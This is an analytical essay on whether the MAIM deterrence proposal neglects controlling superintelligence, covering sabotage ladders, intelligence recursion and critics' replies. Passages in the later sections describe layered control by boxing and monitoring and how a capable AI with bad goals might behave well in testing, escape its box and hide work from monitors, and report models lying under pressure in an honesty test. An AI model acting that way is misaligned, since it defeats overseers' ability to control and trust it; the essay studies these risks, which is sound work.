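# Does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) neglect the problem of controlling superintelligence?

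## What the MAIM proposal says

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced AI. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that expectation should keep states from trying. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

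One objection to MAIM is that deterring a rival does nothing to make a superintelligent AI controllable once somebody builds it. The strength of this objection depends on the assumptions about control in the argument for deterrence.

### The three parts of the strategy

MAIM is the deterrence part of a three-part strategy, and it concerns superpowers. The second part, nonproliferation, concerns terrorists and other rogue actors, who are harder to restrain with threats. The authors want governments to track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, and developers to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The third part, competitiveness, is about how a state can stay strong. The authors recommend that it make AI chips at home so as not to depend on Taiwan, bring AI into its armed forces, write legal rules for AI agents, and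 soften the political shock of automation. Most of their measures for keeping AI under control are in the nonproliferation and competitiveness parts, outside the argument for MAIM itself.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), Hendrycks distinguished this from artificial general intelligence, a term some people use for AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. A superintelligence would far outdo the world's experts at practically everything, including weapons research and AI research.

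Alignment means making an AI's goals and values fit what people intend. The control problem is the wider problem of keeping an AI more capable than its makers under meaningful human direction. Alignment is one way to solve it, since an AI that shares its makers' goals gives them little to fear. Another is to monitor and restrict an AI whose goals are in doubt. Loss of control is the event or process by which humans lose meaningful control over AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how this could happen gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to machines, through the deliberate release of an AI agent without safeguards, or through a runaway research process it calls an intelligence recursion.

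### Why rivals would sabotage the project

The case for MAIM is a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents in its simplest form. If one state races to build superintelligence and succeeds, it will either keep control of the system or lose it.

If a state loses control of a superintelligence it builds, every state is in danger, including rivals that did not choose to take the risk and had no say in how much care was taken.

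If the state keeps control of its superintelligence, its rivals face a different danger. A superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, and the state that owned it might soon field weapons that nobody else could counter. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure in one strike. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving one state in complete dominance over the rest. They give as examples sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding and a missile defense that could stop a retaliatory strike. They grant that some of the most important weapons may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

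Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of the paper in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues more generally that it is hard to imagine anything a state could say or do beforehand that would still bind it after it had gained a decisive advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer constrain it.

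So the rivals have reason to disable the project whether or not the state running it could control a superintelligence. A state that foresees this holds back from racing because it would probably lose its project. If this deterrence works, no attack takes place.

A little notation shows how small a part control plays in the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the racing state keeps control of its superintelligence. Let *D* be the harm a rival expects from living under a state that has kept control, and *L* the harm it expects from a loss of control. A rival that does nothing then faces an expected harm of

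*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is a weighted average of *D* and *L*, so it can never fall below the smaller of the two. If sabotage would work and the rival would lose less from it, including through any retaliation, than either *D* or *L*, then sabotage is the better choice at every value of *p*. An optimist who thinks alignment is easy (*p* close to 1) and fears domination therefore makes the same decision as a pessimist (*p* close to 0) who fears catastrophe.

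The argument therefore does not depend on states believing that alignment is hard. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post announcing the paper, Hendrycks (2025) wrote that rival states would see an American superintelligence as an existential threat "regardless of whether it is controlled". One commenter called this a big selling point, since governments would only have to believe that superintelligence is possible. A joint pause on safety grounds is harder to argue for, because each government must first be persuaded that it could not control what it built.

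A rival might not hold even the weaker belief. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more inclined than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that shares this doubt has no reason to threaten sabotage. The rival must also expect a large gap in ability. If two states move toward superintelligence a few weeks apart and stay that close, neither can dominate the other, and the only remaining motive for sabotage is the fear of losing control of the AI.

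*Superintelligence Strategy* cites two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These cases are good evidence that fear of a rising rival makes people consider extreme measures, but because neither attack happened, they are weaker evidence that states carry them out.

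### The escalation ladder

The paper's name for an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project is a "maiming attack". Such attacks range from mild to severe, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options as the rungs of a ladder:

- espionage, which tells a state how far its rival has come;
- covert sabotage, which degrades the rival's work without an open confrontation;
- overt cyberattack on the facilities that the project depends on;
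- kinetic attack, meaning physical force against datacenters;
- wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think that kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, and they write that they are not advocating attacks. They recommend that states explain to each other in advance which actions would draw which response. Escalating gradually also lets a state signal to its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja note that where talks have failed, a state can use an early, limited act of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line.

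Other recommendations aim to keep a maiming attack from turning into a war. States should build datacenters far from cities, so that disabling one, or the power plant that feeds it, does little harm to civilians. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks compared this to the nuclear practice of "city avoidance", in which the superpowers came to prefer military bases to cities as missile targets. Rivals should also have some view into each other's datacenters, because a state that can see what a project is doing is less likely to panic and strike.

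### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the condition in which no nuclear power dares to strike first because the victim could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the name largely to allude to MAD and that the two differ in many ways. The main difference is that under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this kind of preemption to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program.

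Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that much of what makes MAD work has no direct counterpart in MAIM. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and visible in time for a response, and the victim knows who fired. But AI progress comes in small steps, may be hidden, and offers no obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, so a state can keep an arsenal for decades in the hope of never using it, whereas an advanced AI might act on its own and escape the people who built it.

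Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these comparisons apply the wrong standard to MAIM. To retaliate after a nuclear attack, a state needs weapons that survive the first strike, and it must know who attacked. A state that sabotages an AI project before completion needs neither. The threat of sabotage can also deter when nobody could prove who carried it out, because the racing state would still lose its project. This reply answers the objections about retaliation and attribution but not the one about visibility, because preemption depends on detecting a project in time even more than retaliation depends on detecting a missile.

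MAD lets states own nuclear weapons but discourages their use, whereas MAIM discourages states from building superintelligence at all. MAD also has no fixed end, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only "for some years", until states can move to a regime they can verify more reliably.

### Intelligence recursion

Deterrence requires some idea of what a state must not do. The paper's main example is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs its own successors. In ordinary AI-assisted research, by contrast, people still choose the direction and check the results.

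Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner runs 10,000 copies around the clock. Together they would supply the labor of a million researchers, though research also has to wait for chips and for experiments to run. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that research overall would go only ten times faster than it does now, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

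A recursion makes both halves of the dilemma worse. A rival that starts a few months behind might end up the equivalent of years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point in reply to critics who doubt that any state could pull far ahead when the leading countries are only months apart. A recursion also raises the risk of losing control, because each generation of AIs would have wide freedom to design the next while human oversight shrank to very little. Even the racing state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

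For these reasons the authors treat a recursion as a red line, a threshold in AI development that would provoke a maiming attack if crossed. They do not think the line has to be exact. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can start with a somewhat ambiguous threat and clarify it through continuing talks. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to intervene.

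### The strategies the paper rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to three others. A hands-off strategy would place no restrictions on AI developers, which they think fails to address both terrorism and the chance of losing control of AI. Under a voluntary moratorium, everyone would stop at an agreed point, but militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and without verification each side could cheat. Under a monopoly strategy, one country, in practice the United States, would run a "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence first and dictate terms to the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project, since its datacenters would be easy to find and attack.

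The paper's criticism of the monopoly strategy is a forecast of what states will do, but the paper also recommends a course of action, and readers have found the two hard to separate. Delaney separates them by reducing the argument to three premises and two conclusions, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival, though the roles could be reversed. The premises are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, that China will take maiming action to prevent this, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The descriptive conclusion is that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together under the threat of sabotage, and that people should try to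 bring this about.

In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper concedes that it could have been clearer and endorses both a factual claim and a policy recommendation. The factual claim is that advanced AI projects need so much computing power in so few places that rival states can watch them and cripple them. The recommendation is that states should preserve this vulnerability even if the technology changes in ways that would let them escape it. Critics dispute that sabotage would work that well. The recommendation also depends on a claim about what states would do with the time a standoff gives them, and the dilemma behind the forecast does not support that claim.

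## The objection that deterrence leaves control unsolved, and who makes it

The objection is that even if MAIM works as intended, it does nothing to give people a way to control a superintelligence. Suppose the superpowers watch each other's datacenters, no state dares to start an intelligence recursion, and some years pass without a superintelligence. If somebody then builds one after all, people will still need a way to keep it under their direction.

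Critics tend to make the point in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Threats of sabotage work on governments. They change what a state attempts, and when.
2. Threats do not change whether people can control a given AI. That depends on how its makers built it and how well they understand it.
3. Somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually.
4. So whoever builds it will face the same control problem as if MAIM had never existed.

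### How well the premises hold up

Both sides largely accept that superintelligence will come eventually. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only some years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing is unwise even for a selfish state, gives a reason to think that no such regime could be permanent. Sabotaging large datacenters doesn't stop algorithms and chips from improving. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites. At some point they will be able to surpass today's best systems without using a large datacenter that others could attack.

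Threats may also fail to deter the AI itself. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that nuclear deterrence theory applies to a misaligned AI. A state has cities and industry to lose, but a misaligned AI has nothing comparable. Threatening to switch it off would work only if it foresaw the punishment and valued its own survival, and Gunitsky questions whether an AI whose weights can be copied instantly would care.

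Manheim (2026) is more hopeful in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*. Manheim wants a public agreement to punish anyone who breaks an AI treaty, with a penalty larger than the violator's gain. If a violator built a superintelligence anyway, that AI could learn from the agreement what people wanted done about the violation. But this helps only if the AI already cares what people have agreed, and making it care is a good part of what alignment is supposed to achieve.

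The weak point in the argument is the phrase "a given AI". A threat cannot make a finished system easier to control, but it can affect which system people build, how fast they build it, and how much capability they will give up for safety. Gunitsky, though not discussing MAIM, regards AI safety measures as a kind of coup-proofing because they work by limiting what the AI can do. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and split up the chain of command, which protects the ruler but weakens the army against foreign enemies. If the comparison is right, a competitor that makes its AI easier to control loses ground to its rivals, and a threat that held all of them back would reduce that disadvantage. The argument's conclusion therefore follows only if superintelligence built after a standoff would be no easier to control than superintelligence built without one.

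### Omission, inadequacy or delay

Someone who says that MAIM neglects control may mean that *Superintelligence Strategy* omits the subject or covers it inadequately, or that deterrence only postpones the problem.

Loss of control is one of the two dangers in the dilemma on which Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for MAIM, so it is wrong to say they omit it. Even Wildeford and Delaney, who are skeptical of MAIM, write that the paper raises the risk "clearly" and that they share the worry. It is fair to make the narrower complaint that a threat of sabotage is not itself a method of control.

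In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long review in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the paper's proposals for control are inadequate. He calls its account of how people might lose control "excellent given its brevity". He agrees that competition could push people to hand over control voluntarily, and that a single capable agent loose on the internet might be impossible to remove without unacceptable losses. He also agrees that states under pressure might start a recursion even if they thought the risk very high, and thinks companies might too. But he is "not impressed" by the measures for controlling a recursion, at least as a sufficient answer. He says that current methods for making AIs follow instructions will not scale to superintelligence, and that society should probably invest ten times as much in research on this problem.

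Mowshowitz then adds that good answers "would be a case for moving forward", and not for a solution like MAIM. He makes the remark in passing, but it is also a reply to the objection, which counts the lack of a solution to the control problem against MAIM. On Mowshowitz's view, that lack is a reason to want something like MAIM, because a world that knew how to control superintelligence would have much less to gain from waiting. It therefore seems unreasonable to expect a proposal for delay to include the solution.

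The reply concerns what people should want, and good answers would not end the standoff by themselves, since rivals would still fear domination. The reply also does not show that anyone would use the delay to look for answers, and a delay that will end anyway is worth little if nobody does.

### The charge that MAIM only buys time

Among research papers, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states the objection most plainly. It compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI, including a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, of which MAIM is an example. The paper concludes that even if such a regime dealt with the geopolitical dangers, it "would still leave the world vulnerable to misalignment risks". This seems to conflict with the paper's own description of the regime, in which threats keep AI capabilities low and stop anyone from building dangerous systems. If the threats did that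 forever, there would be no misaligned superintelligence to fear. The two statements are consistent if the regime is temporary or misses some dangerous systems, or if AIs too weak to provoke sabotage could already do serious harm.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Hendrycks's announcement of the paper, admires it as geopolitics and calls deterrence through cyberattacks on AI infrastructure a real advance. But the commenter goes further in objecting, arguing that superintelligence means the end of human rule whoever builds it. The commenter says that either AIs or hybrids of humans and AIs will govern the world, and that the AI part of the hybrids would have to dominate to keep up with an intelligence recursion. The winner of a race between the United States and China would therefore be neither country but "just some AI". The commenter sees no alternative to "superalignment",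 meaning research on how to make a superintelligence that is ethical and friendly to people even when it is completely autonomous, and wants that research done in public so that every AI lab can use it.

This claim is stronger than the objection needs, and it weakens the case for deterrence less than it seems to. If no state can control a superintelligence, the probability *p* in the dilemma is zero, and rivals still have strong reason to stop one another. The commenter's premise is a bigger problem for the later stage of the plan, when states are supposed to build superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. If control is impossible, supervision can't provide it, and the outcome depends on whether the AI has good values. A reader replying to Mowshowitz similarly argued that if an AI were as far above humans as humans are above dogs, people could at best choose its initial preferences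 and then rubber-stamp its decisions. The same reader thought that an AI of roughly human ability would pose only the familiar problems of delegating to a subordinate.

People outside the forum also argue that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. In the paper "Control Inversion," Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argues that highly autonomous AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it (summarized in Clark 2025, in the newsletter *Import AI 435*). Aguirre considers racing self-defeating. MAIM is also meant to stop racing, so a government that accepted his argument would have a reason to abide by the standoff without being threatened.

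Another exchange under Hendrycks's announcement is about how a standoff could end. One participant defended MAIM on the grounds that neither superpower could build superintelligence without the other's consent, and that nobody would consent without strong guarantees against a first strike or the death of everyone. A second participant answered that states able to give each other such guarantees would already be most of the way to solving alignment. On this account, the powers would have to solve the control problem to leave the standoff safely, which would give both a motive to work on it. They would also face a deadline, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware would gradually weaken the threats that sustain the standoff.

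*Against racing to AGI* agrees that deterrence is temporary but treats the delay as a benefit, since people could use the time to develop technical and social safeguards. The paper does not fully endorse MAIM, mainly because the threats could escalate into nuclear war. It argues that deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close and people still had little ability to limit the danger.

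### What the professional critics say about control

Most professional commentary on MAIM is about whether its threats would work. Critics who expect the threats to fail have little reason to consider what problems would remain if they succeeded.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, David Abecassis checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. They cover whether a red line is effective, visible and clearly communicated, whether the threat is credible in both capability and will, whether its costs outweigh the gains from crossing the line, and whether the other side responds to costs at all. None of them concerns whether AI can be controlled, though Abecassis treats loss of control as one of the stakes that governments must weigh. His remedy still bears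 on the objection, because he wants deterrence to begin much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, to prevent advanced AI altogether. The control problem would then not arise for as long as the regime held. He faults MAIM for letting states go on developing AI to a point where stopping is hard, rather than for neglecting control.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND wrote an early critique of MAIM about its credibility and the danger of a hair-trigger balance. In a later paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reads MAIM as an attempt to reduce three dangers by controlling AI development: disruptive power in the hands of states, use by terrorists, and loss of control. He does not accuse MAIM of ignoring loss of control. He proposes an alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium",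 in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch closely for signs of trouble, keep investing in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. Alignment and control appear at the end of his list of resilience measures, after disaster recovery and preparations for working with degraded systems.

The objection applies to Mazarr's plan at least as much as to MAIM, because he would remove the threat that slows development and says little about how people would control what they built. His plan relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and that loss of control will take the form of separate, limited incidents. Resilience is a sensible response to such incidents but would be of little use against a single failure from which nobody could recover. Mueller's later work also emphasizes resilience. In *The AGI Rideout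 Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for ways to make the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to discourage conflict over AI without disrupting American progress.

Wildeford and Delaney come closer to making the objection when they warn that a misaligned AI could bring a catastrophe "where everyone loses". But they set out to judge only whether MAIM describes how states will behave, and they do not fault it for failing to make AI controllable.

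Delaney, writing alone, explicitly includes control in his evaluation of MAIM. He compares a world in which MAIM leads to a long joint slowdown with one in which the United States races to superintelligence unopposed. He values the slowdown at *a*₁ × *S* and the race at *a*₀ × *U*, where *a*₁ is the probability that people solve alignment with the extra time, *a*₀ is the probability that they solve it without that time, *S* is the value of a future that the United States and China share, and *U* is the value of one that the United States dominates.

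The objection amounts to the claim that *a*₁ equals *a*₀. If so, the probability of solving alignment doesn't affect the comparison, and the choice depends only on which future one prefers. But if the extra time doubled the chance of success, from 30 to 60 percent, the slowdown would be the better choice even for someone who valued a shared future at slightly more than half of an American one. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison leaves out the chance of a war, which Delaney treats as a separate scenario. He also puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more at about 25 percent, so there would probably be no such slowdown to use. He recommends alignment research whether or not one favors MAIM, partly because it would shorten the pause the world needs.

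Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. It mentions loss of control as one danger of a race that MAIM is meant to prevent, and again as something that could happen before a rival had time to react. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja replied there to Arnold, Abecassis, the RAND researchers, and Wildeford and Delaney. They address criticisms about escalation, red lines and whether governments will grasp the stakes. They discuss loss of control as a reason for deterring a recursion, but do not answer anyone who says that deterrence leaves the problem of control unsolved.

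Coverage for a general audience has raised other concerns. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* expresses reservations about the comparison with nuclear weapons. The later writing by Aguirre, Gunitsky and Manheim treats control as a serious problem, but it is mainly about racing, deterrence theory and treaties, and none of it develops the objection as a criticism of MAIM. The objection still appears mostly in forum comments and newsletters, and briefly in one research paper.

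## What the authors say about control

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the three ways they think people could lose control of AI. They would use deterrence against a runaway intelligence recursion and nonproliferation against someone releasing a dangerous agent on purpose. They would counter the gradual erosion of control with better forecasting and fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty like those a lawyer owes a client.

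MAIM therefore addresses only one of the three dangers, by preventing a recursion. The authors discuss how people might keep control of a recursion in the nonproliferation chapter, in a passage on AI security.

### Released agents and gradual erosion

The authors' nonproliferation measures don't require developers to secure their model weights against everyone. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks wrote that security against terrorists and insiders is arguably much more important than security against a superpower, which would be "remarkably daunting" to achieve. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he said that security against a superpower would force American companies to dismiss Chinese researchers or put their whole staff through security clearance, take many years, and make rivals more nervous because of the secrecy.

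This choice could make a recursion harder to control. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues in an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Deterrence is meant to keep companies from getting that far, but if it fails, weak security could leave them unable to stop.

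The fiduciary duties are part of a wider legal scheme. Hendrycks told Frazier that the law should hold an AI agent to the standard of a reasonable person and make its developer share responsibility for what it does. Developers would then have to watch their agents more closely or pay for insurance. These rules suit cases where an agent harasses or defrauds someone, but they do less about erosion. Erosion can happen even if every agent serves its user faithfully, because each decision to rely on a machine may be sensible on its own. Forecasting might show governments where those decisions are leading, but if AI supplies the forecasts, people will be relying on AI to judge how much they should rely on it.

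### Recursion control as a "wicked problem"

The authors offer no solution to the problem of controlling a recursion because they think it is a "wicked problem", a kind that has no solution. The term comes from the theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. A wicked problem is open-ended, and each attempt to solve it can create new difficulties. Researchers can make progress by experiment on what are called tame problems, because these have clear boundaries and a test for success.

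Hendrycks and colleagues divide loss of control into a tame part, making current AIs follow instructions, and a wicked part, steering a population of rapidly changing AIs through a recursion. The wicked part would require people to develop safeguards alongside the AIs and keep testing for unforeseen failures.

The authors expect a recursion at full speed to end in loss of control by default. A safeguard that worked on one generation of AIs might fail on the next, which would be more capable and designed by other AIs. A full-speed recursion would not give people time to notice the failure, understand it and repair the safeguard before the following generation arrived. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might also be unable to return to a safer arrangement and try again.

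If the authors are right, it is a mistake to demand that somebody solve control before anyone builds superintelligence. No solution found in advance would cover every AI that a recursion might produce. Society would need a process that could keep correcting itself, and would need to move slowly enough for that process to work.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't justify saying so little about control. Hendrycks and colleagues also classify much of deterrence as wicked, including setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects, yet they still propose an escalation ladder, remote datacenters and inspections. The tame part of control still matters, because a process for controlling successive generations of AIs has to start with AIs that do as they are told.

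When the paper came out, researchers had not solved even the tame part of the control problem. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which Hendrycks and Wang then led, had just released MASK, a test of whether AI models lie under pressure. Researchers asked each model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressed it to say something false and compared the two answers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that none of the 30 leading models stayed honest in more than half of the cases. Larger models knew more facts but were no more honest. Telling a model to be honest helped slightly and altering its internal representations helped moderately, but neither stopped the lying.

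Those were the models of early 2025, but the larger problem remains open. Christiano said in November 2026 that better ways of grading AI behavior would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He said the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues would not rely on a full-speed recursion for this, because they expect it to escape control.

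### Three layers of control

The authors do suggest how people might keep hold of a recursion if one took place. They propose three layers of protection:

- control at the level of the model, which means shaping each AI so that it behaves as its makers intend;
- boxing, which means confining the AIs so that they cannot freely act on the outside world;
- monitoring, which means watching what the AIs do and looking for signs of trouble.

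Several layers are safer than one if they fail independently. If each layer misses one dangerous act in ten, three independent layers would together miss only one in a thousand. But a very capable AI with bad goals might behave well during testing, look for a way out of its box and hide its work from the monitors. All the layers could then fail for the same reason, and together they would miss much closer to one in ten. Boxing also has limits. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a datacenter could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of controlling it.

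People could review the AIs' work, but Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that this would slow the project down. In their example of AIs that do the work of a million researchers, the project would need 10,000 full-time reviewers even if a person could check work in a hundredth of the time a researcher would need to produce it. Hendrycks guessed in the interview with Frazier that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. A developer with so few researchers would have to slow the AIs down, check only a small sample, or let other AIs do the checking.

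A state in a race would be reluctant to slow down, because speed is the reason to start a recursion. The layers therefore depend on conditions outside the laboratory, which is the authors' best reason for treating geopolitics as part of the control problem. That dependence does not show that the layers would be enough under good conditions, and Mowshowitz doubts that they would be.

### How much risk to accept

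Hendrycks and colleagues use an episode from the Manhattan Project as an example of caution about risk. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at about three in a million.

The authors fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk far above Compton's limit. They recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than nuclear war. Officials who felt the same way about losing an AI race might tolerate a ten percent or greater chance of losing control. Ten percent is over 33,000 times Compton's limit. The danger also grows with the number of racers. If three states each ran an independent ten percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

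The comparison makes a good case against racing, but it is less useful for deciding when a recursion would be safe enough to begin. Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a recursion. The authors' account of wicked problems suggests one is unlikely, since it is hard to calculate the probability of failure without a clear test for success. States could still agree to go slowly and stop at the first sign of trouble, but they could not show each other that the risk was below three in a million.

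People might also accept a high risk for reasons other than competition between states. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total well-being. He says that they imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. A standoff might deny them the chance to act, but it would not make them more cautious. If they still ran the leading projects when the standoff ended, the relaxed competition that the authors hope for would not be enough to produce a low tolerance for risk.

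### How the standoff is supposed to end

The authors do not expect or want the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give way to a supervised recursion, in which several states oversee a slow process of AI development, accept only a low risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. They say that if humanity attempts a recursion at all, it should do so in a controlled environment, with extensive preparation and oversight, and without the competitive pressure that makes people reckless. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* particularly praised this policy.

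Each half of the plan addresses one half of the dilemma behind MAIM. Sharing the benefits and the oversight reduces *D*, the harm a rival expects from a controlled superintelligence. Going slowly, with a low tolerance for risk, is meant to raise *p*, the probability that people keep control. A rival could safely stop threatening sabotage only with both a lower *D* and a higher *p*.

Supervision would require states to inspect each other's projects without learning all their secrets. Hendrycks suggests that AI inspectors might one day read a project's code and report only whether it complies with the rules, which could reassure a government that nobody was cheating. But if the rules were inadequate, a project could follow all of them and still produce an AI that nobody could control, so inspection helps with control only once people know what to look for.

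Later statements give less detail about this ending. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might permit the development of superintelligence on more agreeable terms, with clear benefit sharing or "something more multilateral", but that this would come "much later on". In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja describe the next stage as a more verifiable form of deterrence and don't mention a supervised recursion. The two accounts are compatible, because states would need reliable verification before they could supervise anything together. But the reply doesn't explain how the authors expect people to get from deterrence to a superintelligence under human control.

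MAIM only delays the control problem, and the authors would not deny it. Most versions of the objection overlook that the plan uses the delay to prepare. However, the plan lacks a way to tell whether that preparation has succeeded.

### How prominent control is in the authors' case

The charge that the authors omit control is false of the full paper but closer to the truth about the shorter versions, through which many people will have encountered the idea. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed in Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt call superintelligence a wicked problem with "no purely technical fix", but they propose no measures for controlling it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions loss of control as a motive for sabotage and describes AI security only as protection against malicious use. Hendrycks's forum announcement, whose readers as a group worry a great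 deal about control, highlights chip security, superweapons and the case against a Manhattan Project but leaves out the three layers.

The control measures are easy to miss even in the full paper. At the end of the chapter on deterrence, the authors tell readers they may skip ahead, and anyone who does will miss the three layers.

Hendrycks's interview with Frazier suggests a reason for this emphasis. He said that competition largely determines what AI companies do, and that publishing more safety research does not "make much of a difference". He thinks what matters is whether states deter one another from building superintelligence, which countries have secure supplies of AI chips, and whether rogue actors get dangerous capabilities, none of which is a method of control. He also put the chance of a catastrophe or some other extremely bad outcome at about 50 percent, down from about 80 percent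 some years before, so his emphasis on deterrence does not come from confidence that control will be easy.

His view of the companies may be correct while they are racing, but it would apply poorly to a standoff, which is meant to weaken the pressures that make safety research ineffective. If the standoff worked, research on control would become more valuable, and someone would have to do it long before a supervised recursion began.

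Hendrycks and Khoja's reply does little to fill this gap. They argue that a superintelligence "would not be a mere tool" and might not stay under its developer's control. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. These are reasons to deter a recursion, but they don't provide a way to control what comes afterward.

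One passage in the reply connects deterrence with control. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even if a rival is determined to build superintelligence despite threats, other states may push it toward less risky methods by tying their threats to especially risky ones, such as a recursion. They do not say which methods the rival would turn to, or why the resulting superintelligence would be easier to control.

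## Whether a standoff makes control more likely

Defenders of MAIM can answer the objection by saying that deterrence buys time in which people could learn to control superintelligence. A simple sum shows how much that time would have to achieve. Neither side in the debate uses this sum, and the numbers are only an illustration. Let

- *d* be the chance that the standoff holds;
- *N* be the risk of losing control of AI in a race;
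- *L* be the risk of losing control when somebody builds superintelligence after a standoff (a probability here, not the harm it stood for in the dilemma behind MAIM);
- *E* be the added risk of catastrophe because threats and sabotage escalate.

The total risk is then

*d* × *L* + (1 − *d*) × *N* + *E*.

Suppose that a race carries a 40 percent risk of losing control (*N*), that the standoff has a 50 percent chance of holding, and that escalation adds 5 percentage points of risk. If the delay brings the later risk (*L*) down to 10 percent, the total risk is 30 percent, which is lower than the 40 percent of a race without threats. If the delay changes nothing, *L* stays at 40 percent and the total risk rises to 45 percent, because the standoff has added a risk of war without making loss of control less likely. The objection amounts to claiming that *L* is close to *N*.

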